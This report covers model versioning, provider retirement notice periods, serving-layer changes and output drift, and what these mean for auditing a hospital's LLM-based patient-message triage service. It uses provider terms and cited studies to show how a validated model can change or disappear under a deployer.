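# Choosing a model and provider for a safety-sensitive AI workflow: what can be audited and who controls changes

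## The model, the host and what an auditor needs to know

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in response. Organisations use these models in work where a wrong answer can injure someone, and most get the model from a supplier rather than training it themselves. The terms of supply determine which version of the model they use, how long that version stays available, what records are kept, and what the supplier can change without asking them.

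A model's developer is the organisation that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. The host runs the model and answers requests; it may be the developer, a cloud company or another third party. This report uses "provider" for either the developer or the host when the difference does not matter. The deployer uses the model in its workflow and is responsible for the results. An auditor, inside or outside the deployer, checks claims about that workflow against evidence.

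The example used throughout is a hospital service that reads patients' messages and sorts them into urgent and routine, so that nurses see the urgent ones first. Before launch, the hospital tested the service on 400 messages that clinicians had already labelled. It would need 120 days to validate a replacement model. The hospital and its numbers are invented, but the provider terms compared with them are real. Those terms change often, so they are dated wherever the provider gives a date.

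### The path of one request

A patient writes that her chest has felt tight since last night. The hospital's software puts her message and the hospital's instructions on what counts as urgent into a request, then sends it to the host's API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program sends requests to another). Up to this point the hospital controls everything and can keep an exact copy of the request.

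The deployer names a model in each request, normally by its model ID, but the provider controls which weights (the trained numbers that define a model) that name refers to. Some IDs are pinned versions, which the provider says will always refer to the same weights. Others are aliases, which the provider may point at a newer model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, as it stood on 24 November 2026, describes the IDs of its Claude models as pinned, with some aliases left over from earlier generations.

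The name in the request may not be a model ID. In Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, a customer creates a "deployment" of a model, can give it any name, and uses that name in requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* (26 November 2026). If the hospital named its deployment "triage", its request log would show "triage" on every line. An auditor would also need the deployment's settings to identify the model.

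Next, the host's router sends the request to a machine with free capacity. The deployer may be able to limit which regions the router can use. In early November 2026, customers of the Claude service that Google operates could choose a global endpoint, which uses any region with free capacity, a multi-region endpoint, which keeps requests inside the United States or the European Union, or an endpoint tied to one named region. However, single-region endpoints served only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. A hospital required to keep its data in one region would have to stay on an older model or use another service.

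The provider may add instructions to the text before it reaches the model, and the deployer never sees them. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, reported that the overwhelming majority of closed models in chat interfaces have a hidden, undocumented prompt. They also cited many studies in which small changes to a prompt changed a model's output. Their observation about hidden prompts applies to chat products. A business that calls an API writes its own main instructions, but it has no direct way to confirm that the provider added nothing to them.

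The same stretch of the path also contains safety classifiers, which are separate models or rules that inspect requests or answers and may block, alter or reroute them. A patient's message about an overdose might trigger one. The provider sets the classifiers and may also keep the record of what they did. For example, when Claude runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic stores the classifiers' scores on its own systems outside Azure.

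At this step the model first uses its weights, computing a probability for every possible next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Deployers used to have some control over sampling. For instance, they could set a low "temperature" to favour the likeliest token and make answers more repeatable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* (15 October 2026) records that Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a request changes temperature or either of two related settings from its default value. The host also chooses the hardware and the numerical precision of the calculation. Both can affect behaviour, and Michaelov and colleagues note that providers of closed models rarely, if ever, disclose them.

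The provider may return only text, without the probabilities behind it. Michaelov and colleagues use medical diagnosis to show why this is a problem. Most methods for estimating a model's confidence need those probabilities, and a percentage that the model writes on request isn't guaranteed to reflect them. The hospital would see the word "routine" but couldn't tell whether the model strongly favored that label or almost chose another.

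The hospital can log what it sends and receives, while the host keeps whatever records its terms provide for. Matching the two sets of records requires a shared identifier. Foundry puts two such identifiers in the header of each response so that support staff can trace a request through both Anthropic's and Microsoft's systems. The hospital's software then uses the model's answer to place the message in one of the two queues.

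The serving layer is everything around the weights that shapes an answer (routing, classifiers, hidden instructions, precision, sampling). Anthropic holds the weights constant for a given model ID but states that the router, classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a compound system and argue that outsiders cannot separate the model's effect on behaviour from that of the other components. This is a serious obstacle for scientists trying to explain a model. Michaelov and colleagues allow that the whole system could still be evaluated as a commercial product if versions stayed fixed.

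The hospital is in this less demanding position because it needs messages sorted correctly but doesn't need to know why the sorting works. However, its test on 400 messages covers the whole path as it was that day, so a good result may not hold for the same weights behind another host's serving layer.

### Five supply routes

Who controls the serving layer depends on which of five main ways the deployer used to obtain the model. The table also shows who sets the retirement date, after which a host stops answering requests for a model ID.

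| Route | Who runs the model | Who handles accounts and billing | Who sets the retirement date | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer | Claude API |
| Developer-operated service sold through a cloud | Developer | Cloud company | Developer | Claude Platform on AWS; Claude in Microsoft Foundry |
| Cloud-operated platform | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Claude in Amazon Bedrock; Google-managed Claude on Google Cloud |
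| Third-party host of an open-weight model | Third party | Third party | Third party | A downloadable model on a rented service |
| Self-hosting | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | A downloadable model on the hospital's own servers |

Anthropic and its partners, for example, sell the same Claude model by several of these routes, under names that are easy to confuse. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic listed the Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon Web Services) and Microsoft Foundry as platforms it operates itself, and Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud as platforms its partners operate.

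That list soon went out of date. On 23 October, Gerstenhaber (2026) announced an Anthropic-managed option alongside the existing Google-managed one in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, and by 17 November Google Cloud was presenting the two side by side. Google is the data processor in the Google-managed version, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* (23 November 2026); the Anthropic-managed version also runs on Google's cloud but offers the full set of Anthropic's own platform features. An auditor who is told only "We use Claude on Google Cloud" therefore can no longer tell who runs the model. The auditor could find out from the hospital's code, because programs using Anthropic's Python software kit connect to the Google-managed service through a component named AnthropicVertex and to the Anthropic-managed service through AnthropicGoogleCloud.

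Amazon's customers face the same ambiguity, because both of its Claude offerings appear on an Amazon bill, and it matters more for an audit. On Bedrock, AWS operates the system, sets the usage limits and processes the data. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic does all three for requests and answers, while AWS supplies the login and billing (Anthropic, *Claude Platform on AWS*, 13 November 2026). AWS's undated *Claude Platform* adds that AWS does not share Bedrock customers' data with Anthropic.

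In May 2026 AWS warned that its standard compliance programmes, certifications and audit reports do not cover Claude Platform on AWS. These cover Bedrock and include SOC reports, in which independent accountants examine a service company's controls, and eligibility under HIPAA, the American law on health data. If the hospital bought Claude Platform on AWS and gave its auditor Amazon's SOC report, the report would describe the controls of a company that does not run the model.

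Anthropic operates Claude even when Foundry customers choose to have it run on Azure hardware. In an undated announcement, Microsoft names Anthropic as the operator of the inference (running the model), the data processor and the party responsible for the service-level agreement, which sets out the service a customer can expect.

OpenAI's models are also now available through several routes. Its exclusive distribution arrangement with Microsoft expired in April 2026, and it has since added AWS and Google Cloud, as KSL's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* reported that October. According to the same report, which draws on a stock-market filing reviewed by Reuters, 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A new route can open before all its data protections are in place. When the Google offering opened as a private preview, Google had not yet added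 options for zero data retention but planned to, according to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026). Under zero data retention, a provider does not keep the content of requests and answers after processing, subject to stated exceptions.

In the table, third-party hosting and self-hosting both require an open-weight model, one whose weights others can download and run. A third-party host controls its serving layer much as a cloud company does, but the deployer can obtain the same weights and compare results. With self-hosting, the deployer controls every layer and has to run and document each one.

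### What the auditor asks

Suppose a nurse opened the message about the tight chest eleven hours late because the service had marked it routine. An auditor investigating the delay has five questions.

1. **Which model answered?** The hospital's log shows the name that it requested. Evidence about the weights that actually ran has to come from whoever ran them.
2. **What input reached the model?** The hospital can produce the text it sent, including the version of its own instructions in force that day. Anything that the provider added or removed afterwards is missing from that copy.
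3. **What did the model return, and what did the workflow then do?** These call for separate records. The model may have returned "urgent" and a fault in the hospital's own software may have put the message in the wrong queue.
4. **Does the service still behave as it did when the hospital tested it?** The hospital can rerun its 400 messages and compare the answers with the old ones, provided that it kept the old ones.
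5. **Who can change the service or stop it?** On Bedrock the answer includes Amazon. On Claude Platform on AWS it includes Anthropic for the model and Amazon for the account. On the hospital's own servers it includes anybody with an administrator's password.

These questions involve both auditability, which is whether someone can check a claim about the workflow, and control, which is whether the deployer can decide what happens to the workflow. Buyers can easily confuse the two, because a provider's careful documentation of its changes can make it seem that the customer controls the service.

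The hospital could be able to audit its workflow without controlling changes to the model, or the reverse. For example, if it uses a pinned Claude version through Anthropic's own API, stores every request and answer, and files the email announcing the model's retirement, an auditor can check what the hospital asked for, what answers it received and when the model will be retired. But the hospital cannot delay the retirement. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and that minimum is half the time the hospital needs to validate a replacement.

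So the hospital moves the service to an open-weight model on its own server, where no outside company can retire it. A technician later replaces the model with a newer release, and the server keeps no record of which file it loaded. The hospital controlled that change, but it can no longer show which model sorted the messages that week. It could have shown this with a log of the files and their digital fingerprints, whereas moving Anthropic's retirement date would have required Anthropic's agreement.

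## Model names, pinned versions and retirement dates

The hospital tested one model on 400 messages, and the results are evidence about that model. The model name in each request determines whether later messages go to the same model, which is available only until its retirement date.

### How a name leads to a model

The hospital cannot decide which weights a model ID refers to, but it can choose a pinned ID. Many pinned IDs contain a date, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, the version of GPT-4.1 that OpenAI released on 14 April 2025. Anthropic's pinned IDs have had no date since its 4.6 generation, so an Anthropic ID without a date is not necessarily an alias. For example, claude-sonnet-4-6 is pinned, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the newest dated version of Sonnet 4.5. The two names have the same form, so an auditor reading the hospital's code could easily confuse them.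 Anthropic says people commonly mistake its newer dateless IDs for aliases that point to the latest version, but it gives every updated version its own ID.

The same version can also have a different ID on each host. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 on Anthropic's API and anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0 on Amazon Bedrock. An auditor comparing logs from two hosts would need to match these IDs.

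OpenAI has also moved to dateless names, but it is less clear about whether the model behind a name can change. It offered GPT-5.1 both as gpt-5.1 and as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, and still gave GPT-5.4 nano a dated ID in March 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* up to 24 November 2026 lists the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models only under dateless IDs, such as gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-luna. OpenAI identifies gpt-5.6 there as an alias for gpt-5.6-sol, but does not state that gpt-5.6-sol or gpt-6-luna will always refer to the same weights. In September it fixed an image-encoding fault in GPT-6 Luna without changing the ID. Before testing one of these models, a hospital that needs a pinned version should ask OpenAI to state in writing whether the ID is pinned.

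OpenAI also offers an alias, chat-latest, for the newest model in its ChatGPT product, and pointed it to a new model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. If the hospital had begun its 120-day validation on 6 August, the model would have changed twice before the validation finished. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

Google has similar aliases. It moved gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. One customer, in the forum post *Prepaid credits depleted ~10x faster than expected*, reported that the alias moved again around 21 July, to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The customer was using it for short classification tasks, much like the hospital's. The new model reportedly cost about five times as much per token and also generated hidden reasoning, which Google billed as output. The report comes from one person seeking a refund,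 but it shows how a deployer might learn of a change from the bill.

### Redirects from an old name to a new model

A provider can also redirect a name that looked permanent. On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated gemini-3.7-flash (announced the end of support for it) and began sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had become generally available, Google's label for models ready for production, only 56 days earlier. On the same day as the deprecation, Google also redirected gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. Its release notes contain no earlier warning of either redirect.

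A customer who had read Google's documentation would probably not have expected this. Google's *Gemini deprecations*, last updated on 1 June 2026, gave no shutdown date for gemini-3.5-flash and defined a shutdown as turning a model off completely. On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns a 404 error, according to Google's *model versions*. An alarm triggered by that error would not have gone off in October, because requests to the old name still succeeded.

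The new model scored higher than the old one on most of the tests Google published. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives the new model 90.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, against 81.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, fell slightly, from 45.7% to 45.4%. The hospital can't tell from either result which of its 400 messages would now go to a different queue.

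Facchini (2026) argues in *Auditing a Moving Target* that providers disclose such replacements on their websites but not in the model's response, where an auditor would need the information. Facchini drew this conclusion from documents. The paper's test after the redirect requested gemini-3.8-flash by name, so it doesn't show what the response would have contained if the request had used the old name.

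### Terms at six providers

The table compares the published terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each state a minimum notice period. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives the rule for models launched on Bedrock on or after 7 September 2026. Mistral's terms and Google's notice periods come from Facchini, who read both on 29 October 2026.

| Provider | Model names | Minimum notice | At retirement | Source and date |
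|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated IDs for older models; no stated guarantee found for dateless GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 IDs; aliases move | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail | OpenAI, November 2026; OpenAI, 24 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | All model IDs pinned; short aliases for models before generation 4.6 can move | 60 days | Requests fail | Anthropic, 15 October 2026; Anthropic, 24 November 2026 |
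| Google (Gemini API) | Version IDs, which Google may redirect; "latest" aliases move | None for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail or go to a successor | Google, October 2026; Facchini, 29 October 2026 |
| Mistral | Dated IDs; aliases can change without notice | 6 months if generally available; otherwise 1 month | Model withdrawn | Facchini, 29 October 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Fixed weights for each generally available version; deployments may move to another version | 60 days | Automatic upgrade or error, depending on deployment type and settings | Microsoft, May 2026 |
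| Amazon Bedrock | IDs for individual models and versions | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail | AWS, undated, for launches from 7 September 2026 |

Claude in Microsoft Foundry is an exception to the Foundry row, since it follows Anthropic's retirement dates.

Third-party hosts of open-weight models may give much less warning. Together AI, the host that Facchini used for DeepSeek's models, promised two to three weeks' notice of a removal and three days' notice of a redirect. In May 2026 it withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its shared service. Because the model's weights were public, another host might still have offered it, but the hospital would have had to repeat its test there.

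Facchini compiled the notice periods by coding 43 passages from six firms' documents. One person did the coding, with help from a language model, and checked each code against its source. None of the firms promised a full year's notice, and the promises Facchini found were in documentation that providers can edit, not in contracts.

### Microsoft's upgrade settings

When Microsoft makes a model generally available, it normally sets the retirement date 18 months ahead, although some developers set a shorter life. It does not extend these dates, so the hospital could put the date in its calendar well before Microsoft's 60-day reminder. However, Microsoft names the official replacement only about 90 to 120 days before retirement. It waits in case a better model appears. A hospital that relied on that announcement would have about 120 days at most to switch.

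For standard deployments, the customer chooses what happens next. Microsoft described three settings in April 2026, which its software calls by the names below:

- **OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable** moves the deployment as soon as Microsoft makes a newer version the default. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default.
- **OnceCurrentVersionExpired** keeps the deployment on its current version until retirement, and then moves it to another version.
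- **NoAutoUpgrade** never moves the deployment. After retirement it stops working and returns an error.

With either automatic setting, the hospital's deployment would still be called "triage" after an upgrade, and its request log would look the same as before. NoAutoUpgrade would instead cause an outage. This is safer for the hospital, as long as nurses can read the messages unsorted in the meantime, because they would notice an outage quickly but might not notice an untested model marking some urgent messages as routine.

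An automatic upgrade can be a large one. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved the standard deployments that used them to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available as a standard deployment in any region until the upgrade introduced it in eight. Customers could have tested it beforehand only under a different deployment type from the one they were going to use.

Customers with Microsoft's provisioned deployments, which reserve capacity, have to migrate to the replacement model themselves. It becomes available in their regions only about 30 days before the old model retires.

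The customer can write a program to check a model's status, but Microsoft uses the label "Deprecated" in two ways. In its documentation, a "Deprecated" model still works for existing customers. In the data its API returns, "Deprecated" means the model has already retired, and the label for one that still works is "Deprecating". A hospital whose alarm checks the API for "Deprecated" would get the warning only after the model had retired.

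### Bedrock's notice periods

For each model launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, the deployer has to check the model card, the AWS page describing it. The card gives the earliest possible end date, where one applies, and a notice period of either six months or 45 days. Most models have six months, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's own retirement terms, including their exceptions for safety and compliance. AWS does not migrate customers automatically, so requests to a model fail after its end date.

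Once the notice period starts, new customers can't adopt the model, and existing ones may lose access after 15 days without using it. A hospital that keeps a second, already validated model as a backup could therefore lose it unless it uses the model regularly. Google introduced a comparable limit on 18 September 2026, when it restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them. A similar limit might explain why users in a forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, reported 404 errors from a model that Google still listed as available.

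Older Bedrock models come under different terms: AWS keeps them on the platform for at least 12 months and gives at least six months' notice, according to its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, though the price may rise for the second half of that period. These terms can keep a model available after its developer has withdrawn it. Anthropic was due to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, while AWS planned to keep it until 8 April 2027, 129 days longer.

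A cloud platform can also retire a model sooner than the developer does. In May 2026, Microsoft listed 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI later set a January 2027 shutdown date for that version on its own API.

AWS's list also includes notice periods of only 31 to 43 days, much shorter than six months, for several older Claude models in some regions. One of these models, Claude 3 Haiku, had received the full six months in other regions. The list gives no reason for the difference.

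### Promised and actual notice

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, 92 days later. It gave the same notice for GPT-4o and the smaller versions of both models.

Facchini counts GPT-4.1 as a case where OpenAI fell short of its own policy, and notes that OpenAI gave no reason. The policy allowed the shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but customers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had one. OpenAI gave GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 their full six months, and it also gave six months to GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised model for which it had promised only three. So six months is common at OpenAI, but a hospital can't count on it.

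The other case Facchini could check was Mistral's. Mistral promised six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but it announced the retirement of mistral-large-2411 on 27 February 2026 and retired it on 31 May, 93 days later. The evidence here is a little weaker because Facchini read Mistral's policy in October, eight months after the announcement, and the comparison assumes that Mistral had already made the same promise in February. Two cases are also too few to show how often providers give less notice than they promise.

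Anthropic has shortened the notice it promises before retiring a model. In about September 2024, it promised six months' notice for its current models and guaranteed that they would remain available for at least one year after launch. It promised only 60 days' notice for its first generation of Claude models, which had little use by then. By October 2025, it promised at least 60 days' notice for all publicly released models, and that minimum was the same a year later.

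Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how a policy change can affect a model already in use. In 2024 Anthropic guaranteed the June version until June 2025 and also made a general promise of six months' notice before retiring a model. It kept the model past the guaranteed date but then retired it with 76 days' notice. A deployer who had planned around the 2024 promise would have had over three months less than expected to move to another model.

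Anthropic's record since then is consistent with its new minimum. Earlier in 2025, it had given about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3. Every retirement it announced from December 2025 to September 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice. The hospital should therefore treat 60 days as the likely notice from Anthropic, not the worst case.

### Whether an audit carries over to the successor

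Short notice is more than an inconvenience if the successor differs from the old model in ways that matter. Facchini tested for such differences in another high-stakes task, deciding whether to fund a start-up. Facchini gave each model the same business pitch with different founder profiles and asked whether to invest and how much. The profiles varied the founder's name, which signalled gender and origin, and the university, which was either elite (such as Harvard) or less prestigious (such as the University of Utah). Each run had 5,400 requests.

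In Study 2, Facchini compared models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral with their successors. He measured nine effects in each model, including how much it favoured founders with elite university degrees, female names or particular origins. Taken together, these effects differed significantly between the old model and its successor in all four pairs (p = 0.005 for Google and p < 0.001 for the others). Every model favoured founders from elite universities, but not necessarily to the same extent or in the same way.

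DeepSeek's models show the problem most clearly:

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3.1, September 2025 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all founders funded | 58.9% | 73.9% |
| Elite advantage in the chance of funding | 6.8 percentage points | 33.5 percentage points |
| Elite advantage in amount, among funded founders | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Elite advantage in average amount, counting rejections as zero | €31,421 | €75,055 |

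The old model favoured elite founders mainly by giving them more money. The new one gave more similar amounts to the founders it funded but rejected non-elite founders much more often. The elite founders' advantage in the average amount more than doubled, but an auditor who repeated only the old check, on amounts among funded founders, would have concluded that the advantage had fallen by about two thirds. The amounts among funded founders are also hard to compare between the models, because each model funded a different group of people.

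This was the only pair in which the change in elite advantage remained significant after Facchini corrected for 36 comparisons. For Mistral, the standardised effect, which divides the advantage by the spread of the amounts, rose from 0.23 to 0.51, but the advantage in euros did not change detectably. The new model's amounts varied much less, which made a similar gap look larger on the standardised scale.

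In three of the four pairs, Facchini measured the old model in September 2025 and the successor in September 2026, so the differences could reflect the year between measurements as well as the change of model. Facchini ran both models on the same day only for the OpenAI pair, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The nine effects differed in that pair too, although the change in elite advantage was not significant after the correction. Facchini also finalised the study's hypotheses after collecting the data, and presents the study as a check of whether the data fit the theory rather than as a confirmatory test.

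The passage of time makes the differences harder to explain, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on an old audit. A hospital using last year's results to judge this year's successor model would face both sources of change at once. Facchini's study doesn't show whether a new model would sort patients' messages better or worse, but it does give the hospital a reason to repeat its whole test and to look for errors that the old model did not make.

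### Fitting 120 days of validation into the notice

Suppose the hospital used Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's API. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire the model on 30 November, 61 days later. If the hospital began validating a replacement on the day of the announcement, it would finish on 28 January 2027, 59 days after the retirement. It would have to cut the validation short or spend those 59 days either running an unvalidated model or having nurses read the messages unsorted.

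For GPT-4.1, the 92 days' notice from OpenAI would be 28 days too short for the hospital's validation. Watching for new models would not have closed that gap if the hospital wanted GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommended. OpenAI released it on 22 September 2026, only 114 days before GPT-4.1 was due to shut down, so a validation that began that day would have finished six days late. In some cases, OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

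With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hospital would have had no time to test the new model after the announcement, and would have been sorting messages with it from 8 October without having done so.

The hospital could start validating a replacement before Anthropic announces a retirement. Anthropic publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each model, and recent retirements have come close to it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both retired on that date, and Claude Sonnet 4 retired 32 days after its date. For Sonnet 4.5 the date was 29 September 2026, so a hospital that allowed 120 days would have started on 1 June and finished before the announcement. It would have needed to choose the candidate itself, because Anthropic recommends a replacement only when it announces a retirement. It would also have to repeat the validation for each new model. If a hospital can count on a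 model for only a year, 120 days of validation takes up about a third of that time.

The hospital could also have gained time by moving to another host. AWS planned to keep Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock until April 2027, long enough to validate a successor. But it closed the model to new customers on 8 October, eight days after Anthropic's announcement. In those eight days, the hospital would have had to open an account, start using the model there and check that Bedrock's serving layer did not change how the model sorted the messages.

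## Changes in behaviour under an unchanged model name

A model's answers can change even though a pinned version fixes its weights until the model retires. The hospital could send its 400 test messages to the same model ID in March and again in September and get different labels. This change over time in what a model ID returns for the same input is called drift. It causes no error message, and the model name in the hospital's log would stay the same.

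### What can change around the weights

Anthropic's pinning covers the weights but not the serving layer. It tells customers that if a previously stable ID behaves unexpectedly, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. According to Facchini, OpenAI states in its documentation that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and can alter the output of the same model. Neither statement includes the dates of the changes, so if the number of messages marked routine suddenly rose, the hospital would have no date to compare with the rise.

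A router can affect answers by sending requests to machines with different hardware or software. A safety classifier can affect them more abruptly. If the provider made it stricter, a patient's message about an overdose that used to reach the model might be blocked. In July 2026, Anthropic returned its Fable 5 model to service with the same weights and a new safety filter.

A change in numerical precision is harder to see from outside. A host can round the weights to fewer digits so that the model runs faster or on cheaper machines. The rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which word the model produces when two are almost equally likely. A deployer could reasonably ask whether the provider counts this rounding as a change to the weights.

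The provider also chooses a value for every setting that a request leaves out. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed one of these defaults in its Agents API, a beta service for tasks with many steps. The service now shortens long conversations in the background unless the customer sets an option to prevent it. A deployer can guard against such changes by specifying a value for every setting that the API accepts.

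Turning reasoning (the text that some models generate before they answer) on or off can greatly change a model's behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gave a small open-weight model further training on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off, using the same weights. Kaplan had damaged this model on purpose, so an ordinary model would probably not show so large a gap, but a deployer who tested this one only with reasoning on would have missed the damage.

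Requesting a reasoning level doesn't guarantee that the model reasons at all. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral dilemmas. At the "low" reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Luna produced none on 60.5%. The hospital should therefore log both the reasoning level it requested and, where the API reports it, how much reasoning each answer used.

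Faults are easier to document than most other causes of change, because the provider may announce the repair. The image-encoding fault in GPT-6 Luna also affected GPT-6 Sol and made both models worse at understanding images. OpenAI fixed it on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing the models, and recommended that customers who used images rerun their evaluations. If the hospital had tested GPT-6 Luna on photographs of rashes before the repair, its results would have been out of date afterwards.

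OpenAI gave different advice in March, when it fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4. It said that quality might improve for some uses and told customers they didn't need to do anything. That advice doesn't suit a validated workflow, because a model that reads images better on average can still put some borderline cases in a different queue than before.

Stating a setting explicitly doesn't always help either. Until a fix in January 2026, two of OpenAI's image models edited pictures at high fidelity even when customers asked for low fidelity. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster and said the model and its weights were unchanged, but its announcement included no comparison of answers before and after.

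### Why identical requests can get different answers

Two identical requests sent a second apart can also get different answers, with no drift at all. One reason is deliberate: the host draws each token at random. The model first gives every possible token a score, and the temperature, T, determines how strongly the draw favours high scores. A token with score s_i gets the probability

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

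Suppose that for one message "urgent" scores 2, "routine" scores 1 and every other token scores too low to be chosen. At a temperature of 1, the model would answer "urgent" 73% of the time and "routine" 27%. At 0.2, it would answer "urgent" more than 99% of the time. At zero, the host takes the token with the highest score.

Answers can vary even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers as they add them. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the total of such numbers, called floating-point numbers, still depends on the order of the additions.

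The order can depend on how many requests other customers are sending. Hosts process requests in batches to use their chips fully, and the size of a batch can change how a chip divides up its sums. The hospital's message might be processed with slightly different arithmetic at noon, when the service is busy, than at three in the morning. The difference matters only when two tokens have almost equal scores. But if a model reasons before it answers, one different token near the start can change the rest of the reasoning.

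*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured the combined effect by sending identical requests 20 or 30 times and dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature zero, the ratio was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API and 0.09 for a small Llama model on a local machine. In 30 runs, that would be about seven different answers from GPT-4o mini and three from Llama. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run of either model gave a new answer.

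These figures overstate the problem for a service like the hospital's. Nicholson counted any difference in wording as a new answer, while the hospital needs only one of two labels. The comparison between the API and the local machine is also weak because it uses two different models, both small and old by 2026, and the paper describes the Llama model inconsistently.

### Fewer controls over repeatability

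Claude 4.7 and later models reject changes to temperature, top_k and top_p. Top_k limits sampling to the k most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Anthropic suggests guiding the model's behaviour with the prompt instead, but sampling stays random even if the prompt requests consistent answers.

OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, which does not accept custom temperature or top_p values. It also does not return log probabilities, which a deployer can use to calculate how likely the model was to choose each token.

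Log probabilities would have helped the hospital notice drift early. Suppose the probability of "urgent" for the message about the tight chest fell from 95% to 60%. With the temperature at zero, the label would stay "urgent" until the probability fell below 50%, but a record of probabilities would show the decline before then.

The hospital can recover some of this information by sending each test message ten times and counting the answers. This would show a fall from ten "urgent" labels to six, but it would cost ten times as much and couldn't distinguish a 95% rate of "urgent" labels from a 99% rate. In live use, the hospital could send each message several times and take the majority label. This would make the result more repeatable but would not correct a model that is consistently wrong.

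### GPT-4.1 a year later

Facchini's start-up funding experiment tested four models in September 2025. A year later, only the pinned GPT-4.1 from April 2025 was still available under the same name. Facchini sent it 5,400 requests on 14 September 2025 and the same number on 14 September 2026, using byte-for-byte identical prompts. A third run followed on 18 October 2026.

The table shows five of the nine effects Facchini measured. Each is the difference in the average amount invested, divided by the spread of the amounts.

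| Effect on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rather than non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female rather than male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than American university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British rather than American university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

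A joint test for change in the nine effects over the year gave a p-value of 0.005, so a difference at least this large would turn up about once in 200 such comparisons if nothing had changed. The advantage of an elite university fell from 16,950 to 12,966 euros.

The October run makes ordinary variation a less likely explanation for the changes over the year. It did not differ detectably from the September 2026 run on any of the nine effects. The elite effect moved by 0.10 in a year but by only 0.01 in the five weeks between these two runs. But for the effects of female, Latinx and Kurdish names, the change over the year was less than twice the change over the five weeks, so those three may have varied only by chance.

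Facchini cannot say which effect changed, because no individual change was significant in the stricter analysis, which treated each founder name as one unit. The 5,400 requests in each run used only 36 names, and 150 requests with the same name aren't 150 independent pieces of evidence. The fall in the elite effect was significant after correction for nine comparisons when Facchini counted every request separately (p = 0.029), but not in the stricter analysis (p = 0.585). Even the French effect, which changed most, had a p-value of 0.131 in that analysis.

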